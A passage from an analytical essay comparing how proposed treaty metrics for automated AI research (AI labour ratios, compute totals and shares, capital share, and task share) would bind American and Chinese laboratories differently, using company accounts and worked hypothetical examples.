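A laboratory close to the threshold could hire people instead of using fewer agents. The country with 1,000 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 9,000 more could bring the AI share down to 80% by hiring 1,250 researchers, even if they were bad at the job. At the salaries in the earlier example, they would cost $125 million a year in China and $250 million in the United States.

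China could more easily hire extra people to lower its ratio, because its researchers cost less and the government could move university staff onto laboratory payrolls. But the United States would have more reason to do it. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each have 1,000 human researchers, plus AI that does the work of another 21,000 researchers at the American one and 3,000 at the Chinese one. AI then makes up 95% of the American laboratory's labour and 75% of the Chinese laboratory's. If the limit were 80%, the American laboratory would have to hire 4,250 people, for $850 million a year, while the Chinese one would not have to hire anyone. American companies have much more revenue to spend on this, though they might struggle to find so many people who could pass as AI researchers.

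Hiring would not help for long. OpenAI's ratio rose from 3.1 to 5.7 in about three months, which means it was doubling roughly every three and a half months. Doubling the staff would offset only that much growth. Use is growing faster still when measured by the market price of the agents' work, as Emberson does in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. On that measure, doubling the staff would offset about one month of growth.

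A treaty could count hours of real research instead of names on a payroll, but inspectors would then have to judge who was doing real research. It could also weight researchers by pay, so that low-paid recruits counted for less. An American on $200,000 would then count as much as two Chinese researchers on $100,000 each, and China's ratio would double relative to America's even if neither country had padded its payroll. Some of the hiring might also be useful. If the new staff reviewed the AI agents' work, the lower ratio would reflect more human control, and a rule designed to exclude those staff from the count would discourage that control.

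### A limit on total AI labour

Another option is to limit A alone, so that hiring makes no difference. In the first example, the choice of rule completely changes which country is caught.

| Rule | Country with 3,000 researchers | Country with 1,000 researchers | Who is over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of research labour at most 80% | 75% | 90% | The second |
| AI labour at most 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 | Both |
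| AI and human labour together at most 11,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | The first |

With real compute figures, a limit on AI labour alone would bind the United States well before China, because the number of researchers would no longer offset the American lead in chips. This is easier to defend than the same result under a ratio, since more AI labour probably does speed up research, while a small human staff does not. The limit would still require a way to convert agents' work into human labour, and a country could stay under the limit by undervaluing that work.

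AI labour is also only one input to research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. That would multiply research labour by 900. The interviews suggested that progress would speed up by much less, because compute for experiments would probably become the bottleneck.

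Agents and experiments share the same chips, so two laboratories with equal AI labour can progress at very different rates. Suppose an American laboratory has 70 units of compute and a Chinese one has 10, and each uses 5 to run equally good agents. A limit on AI labour would stop both at the same point, though the American laboratory would have 65 units left for experiments and the Chinese one only 5.

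## Whom does a measure of computing power catch first?

With a threshold on compute, inspectors would not have to convert agents' work into human hours, and the threshold could include the chips that run experiments. But people use "compute" for at least three metrics. The first is the total compute that a laboratory or country uses for automated research. The second is internal inference as a share of all the laboratory's compute, which comes from the twelfth metric on Chan and colleagues' list. The third is the capital share, the thirteenth metric on that list, which compares spending on compute with all research spending. A limit on total compute would bind the United States first by a wide margin, but the two shares do not depend on size and could bind either country.

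### Total compute for automated research

The total could count only the chips that run research agents, or it could also count the experiments those agents launch. If experiments counted only when an agent launched them, a laboratory could have a person approve each one with a click and classify it as human research. Negotiators might therefore prefer to count all research compute, including training runs. Figures for this broader total exist in both countries.

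Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* has the best comparison, which covers Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Both Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
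|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | Included under staff | 86 | 48 |
| Research compute as a share of all compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |
| Research compute as a share of all spending except on serving customers | 59% | 51% | 60% |

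Over a full year at the same rate, MiniMax would have spent $189 million on research compute and Z.ai $366 million. Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai. A limit of $1 billion a year would have held Anthropic to a quarter of what it spent, while MiniMax could have increased its spending fivefold before reaching it.

The gap in computing power was probably larger than the gap in dollars. If Chinese companies pay 60% more for the same compute, as AI Futures Project tentatively estimates, Anthropic had about 35 times as much research compute as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Z.ai. A limit set in dollars would therefore favour the United States more than one set in operations (the calculations that chips perform), though the United States would reach either limit first.

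The gap has since widened. In October 2026 Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock-market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and less than a third on serving customers. Research compute therefore cost Anthropic at least $4.5 billion in six months, and perhaps about $6 billion.

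Press accounts of the two Chinese companies' results for the same half-year give research spending as a single sum that includes salaries. MiniMax spent $297 million, up 139% from a year earlier, according to 卜 in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $315 million), up 34%, according to 李 in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*. Anthropic's research compute alone cost roughly 14 to 20 times what either company spent on research in total.

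Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Neither Chinese company's research budget is growing that fast, but this could change quickly. In July, Z.ai raised 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars (about $4 billion), partly for training and computing infrastructure. The total is close to what Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025.

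Contracts for compute could give earlier warning than spending. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure when it first filed its prospectus. Some deals start as late as 2031. A rival government could learn from such contracts, years ahead, that a laboratory would have the chips, but not whether it would use them to run research agents or to serve customers.

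A fixed limit on compute would also allow more automated research over time. 李 reports that Z.ai's cost of producing a token fell by about 80% in the first half of 2026, partly because the company used more Chinese chips. If the compute per token had fallen as far, a limit that allowed 1,000 agents in January would have allowed 5,000 by the summer. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit to hold the amount of research steady, and the lab with the more efficient models would gain most from any delay.

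Like a limit on total AI labour, this metric may not be unfair to the United States, because more compute for automated research probably means faster progress. That argument is harder to make for the two metrics that measure shares.

### Internal inference as a share of compute

Chan and colleagues would have each company report how it divides its compute among several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and service to customers. The simplest version of the metric is:

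internal inference share = compute for internal inference / all compute × 100

Serving paying customers lowers this share without changing the research. In the hypothetical example below, two laboratories match each other in the compute they use for agents and in the compute they use for training and experiments, but the American one has many more customers.

| Units of compute | American laboratory | Chinese laboratory |
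|---|---|---|
| Research agents | 5 | 5 |
| Training and experiments | 45 | 45 |
| Customers | 50 | 5 |
| Agents as a share of all compute | 5% | 9% |
| Agents as a share of research compute | 10% | 10% |
| Agents relative to customers | 10% | 100% |

A threshold of 8% of all compute would catch only the Chinese laboratory. This would be true even if that laboratory were a tenth of the size, with half a unit of compute for agents and half a unit for customers, because a percentage doesn't depend on the total amount. Leaving the compute used for customers out of the denominator removes the difference between the laboratories.

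Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal inference with customers' use to distinguish automation from company growth. This makes sense for one company over time, since a company that is merely growing will probably use more of both. But it makes the comparison between these two laboratories much worse. By this ratio, the Chinese laboratory appears ten times as automated as the other, and a laboratory with no customers would have an infinite ratio.

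The 2025 accounts show the same pattern. Research took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending, 79% of MiniMax's and 95% of Z.ai's. These figures include training and experiments as well as any research agents, so they are broader than the internal inference share, but they show that a laboratory with few customers can devote a larger share of its compute to research.

By mid-2026 the difference had shrunk. Z.ai's cost of sales, which includes the compute that serves customers, rose from 95 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 702 million a year later. Cost of sales rose from about 6% to 25% of the company's combined cost of sales and research spending. At MiniMax, that share rose from 18% to 24%, according to 卜's figures. At Anthropic, customers' share of compute appears to have fallen from 40% to less than a third. These measures differ, but the Chinese companies no longer look like research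 laboratories with few customers. If their use of agents stayed the same, growth in sales alone would have lowered their internal inference shares.

Laboratories often change how they divide their computing power. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, told investors in August that the company adjusts its allocation according to the stage its models have reached, business demand and the return on additional compute. He said text models had the highest priority and received about four times the training resources of video models, according to 第一财经's *上半年收入超去年全年，MiniMax创始人：下一阶段拼速度和决策* (2026). He did not say how much went to research as a whole. Anthropic schedules training around customers' peak hours, a source told Axios for *AI's compute wars* (2026). Inspectors who sampled its chips at noon would find a different split from those who sampled at night, so a treaty would need to use averages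 over months.

The categories are open to dispute. Z.ai is devoting more resources to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever worked. According to 李, Z.ai used this method to raise GLM-5.3's completion rate on coding tasks by more than half over GLM-5.2's, while keeping the model the same size. Each attempt requires running the model, so the chips' activity looks much like inference. Z.ai's share would jump if inspectors counted these attempts as internal inference, but would hardly change if they counted them as training. Agents that write practice problems for the next model are hard to classify for the same reason.

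The share may also be tiny in a laboratory where agents already do much of the work. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices customers pay. If the company had 3,000 researchers who each used $600 a day all year, their agents would cost about $660 million. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The agents would account for about 1.3% of that spending.

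This estimate is rough because the heaviest users probably pull the average well above the median, and customers' prices are not OpenAI's costs. Even if the true share is several times higher, it is much smaller than the 85% of workdays that agents supplied in November. A seemingly cautious threshold, such as 20% of compute, might not apply until long after agents had taken over most of the labour. However, agent use at OpenAI has recently doubled about every month, so the share may not stay small.

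Greater efficiency can also lower the share while automation stays the same. If the American laboratory in the example cut the compute its agents needed for the same research by 80%, and used the freed chips to serve customers, its internal inference share would fall from 5% to 1%.

Companies could probably collect the data, since they already track compute closely. Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job sent to a cluster, and a second program that sorts the logs of internal agents. Getting companies to share the results would be harder, because the split reveals their resources and how productively they use them. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024.

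Chan and colleagues propose confidential reports to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Such totals would hide less about individual companies in the United States than in China. If three American companies report one total, each can subtract its own figure and learn what the other two use together. With dozens of Chinese companies in the total, a company that subtracts its own figure learns little about any other.

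### Capital share

The capital share needs only accounts. Chan and colleagues define it as:

capital share = compute costs for research / all research spending (labour, compute and other costs) × 100

When AI takes over people's work, spending should shift from salaries to compute, raising the capital share. But the capital share also rises when a laboratory starts a bigger training run, pays more for chips or wastes compute. It includes all research compute, without separating what agents use from the rest. Epoch AI found that final training runs account for a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai.

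Epoch AI's figures do not separate research staff from other staff, so an exact calculation is not possible. The nearest equivalent is research compute as a share of all spending except the cost of serving customers. This is 59% for Anthropic, 51% for MiniMax and 60% for Z.ai. Anthropic spent 11 to 22 times as much as the Chinese companies on research compute, but the shares are similar because it also spent 12 to 16 times as much on staff and other costs. A threshold of 65% would have caught none of the three, and one of 55% would have caught Anthropic and Z.ai.

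Epoch AI took its Anthropic figures from reports in *The Information*, a technology publication. In December 2025, *The Information* reported that Anthropic expected a loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion. It also reported $4.1 billion for training, which Epoch AI treated as research compute, and a gross margin of 40%. The other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, would then be the cost of serving customers. Spending on staff and everything else is whatever remains of the $9.7 billion, so an error in any of these numbers would change the share.

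The Chinese companies published detailed accounts when they listed, so the main problem is deciding which costs to include. MiniMax's "other" costs of $86 million were larger than its staff costs, and some had little to do with research. Excluding other costs raises the shares to 75% for MiniMax and 72% for Z.ai. But the staff costs still include people outside research. About three-quarters of employees at each company work in research and development, according to the investment analysts Dolphin Research.

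Z.ai's figures allow a closer approximation of the formula. Its research spending rose 33.6% to 2.13 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, which implies about 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly $225 million, in the first half of 2025. Research compute of $183 million is 81% of that. Z.ai's capital share for those six months was therefore 60%, 72% or 81%, depending on which costs one includes. Two governments could agree on a threshold of 70% but disagree about whether Z.ai had crossed it.

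Chan and colleagues think standard tax definitions of research could help companies report comparable figures. Tax rules differ between the United States and China, so the two governments would still have to choose one country's definitions or write new ones.

Anthropic's filing should be more reliable than the 2025 reports, but its headline figures don't establish the capital share either. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, added third-quarter results. Compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion that quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, which notes that the sum covers more than serving customers. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts operating expenses at $17.5 billion. Compute was therefore 56% of operating expenses, but that figure combines research with serving customers.

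The revenue and profit figures from Nolan and Sacra imply operating expenses of about $17 billion for the first half of 2026. If serving customers accounted for a full third of the $8.9 billion compute bill and research for the rest, research compute was about 42% of spending on everything except serving customers. If customers used less, the share was somewhat higher. Either way, the share seems well below the 59% of 2025, although Anthropic's agents were almost certainly doing more of the research.

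Different accounting may explain much of the fall, since the filing's expenses include stock pay, which the 2025 figure may leave out. A growing company may also hire salespeople, who add to this denominator but would not be counted in a proper capital share. Still, a government relying on the published figures would have concluded that automation was declining.

A laboratory's capital share also depends on whether it owns or rents its chips. MiniMax has no training clusters of its own, and all five of Z.ai's largest suppliers in 2025 were cloud providers, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Their compute costs are therefore mostly rent, which includes the provider's profit and appears in their accounts as they use the chips. Suppose another laboratory buys $300 million of chips that last five years and pays its researchers $60 million a year. If it spreads the cost evenly over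 the five years, its capital share is 50% every year. If a treaty instead counts cash when the laboratory spends it, the share is 83% in the first year and zero for the next four.

Chan and colleagues also mention a broader version, the network-adjusted capital share, which measures how far AI research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This would come closer to measuring the autonomy that worries governments, but it would require data from chip factories, power companies and their suppliers in many countries.

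### Chip prices and salaries

Expensive chips and low salaries both raise the capital share. The table shows each effect separately for a hypothetical laboratory with 200 researchers and a fixed number of chips. The laboratory's agents do the same work in every row.

| Prices | Compute | Salaries | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American prices and salaries | $30 million | $40 million | 43% |
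| Compute costs 60% more | $48 million | $40 million | 55% |
| Salaries are half as high | $30 million | $20 million | 60% |
| Both | $48 million | $20 million | 71% |

A threshold of 65% would catch the laboratory only when it faced both expensive chips and low salaries, which is roughly the Chinese situation. The reason is clear from the ratio of compute spending to salaries. If p is the price of compute, w the average salary, C the amount of compute and H the number of researchers, then:

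compute spending / salaries = (p/w) × (C/H)

In the example, prices and salaries multiply this ratio by 1.6 × 2 = 3.2, so an American laboratory would need 3.2 times as much compute per researcher as a Chinese one to reach the same capital share.

The United States could even push a Chinese laboratory over the threshold by tightening export controls. If the laboratory used the same number of chips at the higher price, its capital share would rise. If it kept its compute budget at $30 million and used fewer chips, its capital share would stay the same, but it would have 38% less compute. The metric would not show in either case that the controls had slowed the laboratory's research.

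Actual salaries in the two countries may not differ by a factor of two. Dolphin Research estimates that MiniMax's research staff cost about 160,000 yuan a month each, or roughly $270,000 a year, which is more than the hypothetical American salary. Top American laboratories may pay several times what MiniMax does. The result depends on the ratio between the two countries' salaries, which is hard to calculate because company accounts can mix researchers with other staff.

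Prices can also distort American companies' figures. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because of compute bought under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than compute from its multi-year deals. Sacra estimates that this short-term compute cost $5 billion. If it cost 25% more than long-term compute, Anthropic paid an extra $1 billion, which raised compute's share of operating expenses from about 54% to 56%.

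Non-cash charges of $2 billion for a programme that matches employees' donations distorted compute's share of operating expenses more than the high price of short-term compute did, though the charges had no connection to chips or agents. Without them, the share would have been 64%.

### Which versions penalise a country with more compute?

A limit on total research compute, whether measured in operations or dollars, will first catch the laboratory that uses the most. If the limit is instead on the share of money or chips devoted to research, whom it catches first depends on what else each laboratory does with them.

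| Version | Country it would probably bind first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total research compute, in operations | United States, by a wide margin | It has far more chips |
| Total research compute, in dollars | United States, by a smaller margin | Chinese companies get less compute per dollar |
| Internal inference as a share of all compute | China, if its laboratories have fewer customers for their size | Customers lower the share |
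| Internal inference as a share of research compute | Unclear | It depends on how laboratories use agents |
| Capital share at actual prices | Unclear; nearly equal in the 2025 accounts | American compute per researcher offsets Chinese prices and pay |
| Capital share at common prices | United States | The Chinese prices and pay no longer offset its compute |

The last row shows what could happen if negotiators tried to make the capital share fairer by valuing both countries' chips and staff at American prices, much as economists do when they compare living standards. Under the invented price and salary differences, and with all staff and other costs treated like salaries, Z.ai's share for 2025 would fall from 60% to 32% and MiniMax's from 51% to 25%, while Anthropic's would stay at 59%. The change would remove a distortion that counts against China, but the three companies would no longer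 be nearly tied, and the rule would bind Anthropic long before the other two.

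## Why does the share of tasks done by AI depend on the laboratory?

The task share, the fraction of research tasks that AI carries out, depends on the laboratory because laboratories do different mixes of work, and AI is better at some kinds of work than at others. Two laboratories that use the same AI equally well can therefore have very different task shares. However, chip prices and salaries do not directly affect the task share, and it is closer than spending or chip counts to what people usually mean by automation.

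### Turning a list of tasks into a percentage

To calculate a task share, one needs a list of tasks, a weight for each task and a judgement of how much of it AI does:

task share = sum of (weight of each task × fraction of it done by AI)

The weights add up to 100%. They can be equal, or they can reflect the hours a person would need for each task.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list for this purpose. O\*NET is an American database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks, and economists use it to estimate how AI might affect jobs. Its task descriptions are too general for AI research. The occupation closest to a frontier AI researcher has 15 tasks, and the first, analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does.

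Epoch AI instead compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming. They fall into six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and other systems, analysing results, and communicating. Its researchers rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
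| 0: Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Nearly everything, in the same way as before |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and put the pieces together |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task, from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
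| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The researchers call their ratings quite subjective. A treaty would also have to specify which rating counts as automated. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied the same scale to the company's own research. The previous month, AI had done none of the work autonomously, led 26% of it and at least collaborated on over 90%. The average rating must have been about three out of five, or 60%. Anthropic's task share for that month was therefore 0%, 26%, about 60% or over 90%, depending on the definition, and it would have exceeded a 70% limit only if collaboration counted as automation.

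The task share also depends on how finely the list divides tasks. If AI leads 30 of 60 equally weighted tasks, its share is 50%. If the negotiators split ten of the other tasks in two, AI leads 30 of 70, and its share falls to 43%. Epoch AI split tasks whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times, and it went into more detail on tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method. This is sensible for forecasting, but with equal weights the added detail lowers AI's share for as long as people do most of the tasks that need taste.

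If tasks are weighted by hours, splitting a task doesn't change a laboratory's score, because the task's hours are split too. But if each laboratory uses its own hours as weights, its score still depends on how it divides its time among tasks.

### Engineering and choosing directions

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Suppose that AI can do 90% of engineering and 20% of choosing directions at any laboratory. Laboratory A splits its work 60/40 between engineering and choosing directions, while Laboratory B splits it 85/15. Their task shares are:

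Laboratory A: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62%

Laboratory B: 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 20% = 79.5%

A 70% threshold would cover Laboratory B but not Laboratory A. It would cover any laboratory where engineering made up more than about 71% of the work. Yet Laboratory A may be closer to the frontier, where researchers have to find out for themselves which ideas work. A laboratory that is catching up can skip some of that exploration.

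Even if Laboratory B had worse AI, with agents that did only 80% of engineering and 10% of choosing directions, its task share would be 69.5%, well above Laboratory A's.

Laboratory B's higher score is accurate, though. Out of every 100 hours of work, people do 38 at Laboratory A and 20.5 at Laboratory B. If human time were the only limit, AI would let Laboratory B do its own kind of work nearly five times as fast, and Laboratory A 2.6 times as fast. But if Laboratory B's work is mostly reproducing what others have found, it will gain less from that speed once it has caught up. Whether Laboratory B is more dangerous depends on whether a government worries more about a rival catching up or pulling far ahead.

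The two scores differ by 17.5 points, which is the difference in how well AI does the two kinds of work (70 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in how the laboratories divide their work (25 points). If AI could do 60% of choosing directions, the gap would shrink to 7.5 points, with Laboratory A at 78% and Laboratory B at 85.5%. The laboratories' scores therefore get closer as AI improves at the work it now does worst.

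The 90% and 20% figures are invented, but Anthropic describes a similar imbalance. In one of its tests, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster on average, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Someone else sets the goal in this test, and Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals itself.

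Those gaps may be closing. Anthropic took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the suggestion from the best model at the time in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This suggests that any figure for AI's part in choosing directions will soon be out of date. It doesn't show that AI usually chooses better than people, because the test only included moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

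### Do Chinese laboratories explore less?

If Chinese laboratories resemble Laboratory B, a metric based on task share would tend to flag them early. The closest published evidence concerns final training runs, which produce the models that companies release. Before a final run, a laboratory also uses compute on experiments, synthetic data and models it never releases. A follower that can skip some of these steps should use a larger share of its research compute on final runs.

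Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese totals come from the companies' listing documents, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations behind each released model:

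cost = calculations / (chip's peak speed per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. They assumed 15–35% for most training, less for reinforcement learning, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation, 10²⁴ calculations would take about 1.1 million chip-hours on the type of chip they assumed, and cost about $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Across their ranges, the same run would cost from $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of assumptions to see how uncertain the totals were. They matched each period's spending with models released about a quarter later, because companies pay for research before they release a model.

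MiniMax's high share fits the idea that followers explore less, but it depends heavily on video models. Denain and Wu estimated that the final run for one of them, Hailuo 02, cost $18 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $51 million. When they excluded the video models, MiniMax's share fell to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. That figure is probably too low, because the total still includes MiniMax's video research.

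Z.ai's share is only slightly higher than OpenAI's, and the true figure may be lower than reported because Z.ai's disclosure covers compute from outside suppliers but omits research on its own hardware. OpenAI's figures also end as much as nine months earlier than the others.

All three shares would probably be higher if measured in calculations instead of money, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If experiments had half the chip utilisation of final runs, OpenAI's share would rise from 9.6% of spending to about 17.5% of calculations.

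Denain and Wu consider the evidence for catch-up growth inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide. It is even weaker as evidence about task shares, because a laboratory's compute spending doesn't show how its staff divide their time. If one researcher chooses a hundred experiments and agents build and run them all, most of the compute goes to exploration even though most of the work is engineering.

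### What the laboratories have measured

Anthropic's 26% is the published figure closest to a task share. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 tasks. It organised these into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how the company carried out each type of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

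The result depends heavily on that second model's judgement. Claude led 26% of the work and at least collaborated on over 90%, so more than 64% was rated exactly 3. If a more generous judge had moved a quarter of that work up to 4, Claude would have led about 42% of the work. 박 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, notes that outside verification would require a common method and a check on the judge by a third party or another company's model.

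The share also depends on when it is measured. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. If its share rose steadily, it gained about four percentage points a month, so comparing one laboratory's August figure with another's May figure could make two laboratories with equal shares appear 12 points apart.

The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure than the share of tasks it does. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The Decoder reports over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included. Both figures are far above 26%, partly because coding is only one kind of research task and partly because Claude can write code while a person closely directs the work.

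AI can write a high share of a laboratory's code without people writing any less. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote seven-eighths of that code, each engineer still wrote as much as before. According to Kwa's analysis of the same figures, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code if coding used to take half of all research time and every advance requires coding and other work in fixed proportions. An eightfold rise would mean that these assumptions are wrong or that most of the extra code adds little to research.

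OpenAI sorted the tokens its coding agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories. In January 2026, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. These figures show how the agents' output was divided among kinds of work but don't include the work people did. If monitoring made up 20% of the agents' tokens, AI could be doing a tenth of OpenAI's monitoring or all of it.

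Anthropic used Epoch AI's rating scale with its own list of tasks, while OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories without the ratings. So even these two American companies' figures are not comparable.

Zhipu's aim of making its next model "fully self-training" is even harder to place on the scale. A model might write its own practice problems, attempt them and learn from the results while people still decide what to build, design the system and choose when to start training. That would rate 5 for some building and running tasks, but perhaps 1 or 2 for deciding. On a stricter reading, the model would also choose research directions. The phrase also describes a goal, not what Zhipu's AI does now. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it has already reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

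| Figure or statement | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% | Research work rated 4 or higher, August 2026 | A Claude model |
| Anthropic: more than 80% | Merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Anthropic, from its code records |
| OpenAI: 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Agents' running time, August 2026 | OpenAI, from usage records |
| OpenAI: six categories of agent work | Division of agents' tokens, January to August 2026 | OpenAI |
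| Zhipu: "fully self-training" | An aim for its next model | Nobody yet |

### Which work belongs to the laboratory?

Two laboratories that use the same task list, rating scale and judge could still get different scores for the same research if one outsources work that the other's employees do. Suppose a laboratory's research takes 1,000 hours, of which AI does 600. People do the other 400, including 200 spent writing practice problems for the next model. If the laboratory hires an outside company to write those problems, it counts only 800 hours as its own, and the share done by AI rises from 60% to 75%.

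Outsourcing can also lower the share. If the laboratory instead buys a dataset that its own AI would have needed 200 hours to produce, AI does 400 of the remaining 800 hours, and the share falls from 60% to 50%. A treaty would also have to specify whether answers distilled from another company's model count as AI labour by the laboratory that uses them.

Shared infrastructure causes a similar problem. Epoch AI's list includes keeping large clusters of chips running, which a laboratory's own staff may do for researchers and customers at the same time. Suppose researchers and their agents do 600 hours of work, 80% of it by AI, and the infrastructure team does another 400 hours, 30% of it by AI. AI's share is 80% if the infrastructure team's work is excluded and 60% if all of it is counted.

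| Infrastructure work included | Total hours | Hours done by AI | Task share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Half, as the part that serves research | 800 | 540 | 67.5% |
| None | 600 | 480 | 80% |

A laboratory that rents its research chips, as MiniMax does, might report the last figure, since its cloud provider does much of the infrastructure work. A company that owns its chips, like Google, would have to decide how much of its infrastructure staff's work to count. Some American laboratories also rent chips, so this is not strictly a difference between the United States and China.

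The line between research and product work matters most for companies with many customers. Epoch AI counts keeping the service stable for customers as a research task, whereas Chan and colleagues exclude product staff from their headcount. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic cites this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done.

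Suppose a small laboratory does ten person-years of research in a month, six of them with AI. If it also counts a repair job in which AI did four person-years of work, the share of its work done by AI rises from 60% to 71%, although its researchers have not handed over any more of their research. At a laboratory ten times as large, the same job would raise the share only to 61.5%. A rule that counted such repairs would probably affect the big American companies more often, because they have more customers, but each repair would affect a small Chinese company's score more.

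Some tasks disappear. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If agents now answer those questions, the share of tasks done by AI should rise, but that rise will be lost if next year's list omits the task because nobody holds office hours any more. Epoch AI also warns that future AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all, which a list of human tasks would not include.

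### Comparing the two countries

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic published its methods so that other frontier laboratories could use them. Chinese laboratories could copy them too, and IT之家 has described the main steps in Chinese. But if each laboratory built a task list from its own records and had its own model assign the ratings, a share of 26% could represent very different amounts of automation in Beijing and San Francisco. A meaningful comparison would need the same task list, weights, minimum rating and dates, and the same rules for outside suppliers and product work.

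It would also need an inspector whom both sides trusted to see the underlying records. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. METR, an evaluation organisation, could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

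A Chinese government that doubted Anthropic's figure for the share of tasks done by AI would have to accept METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind them. The US government would have the same problem if a Chinese evaluator vouched for Zhipu's figure. Sharing the full records might settle the dispute, but a rival could also learn from them how to automate its research faster.

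## Would measuring results treat the two countries alike?

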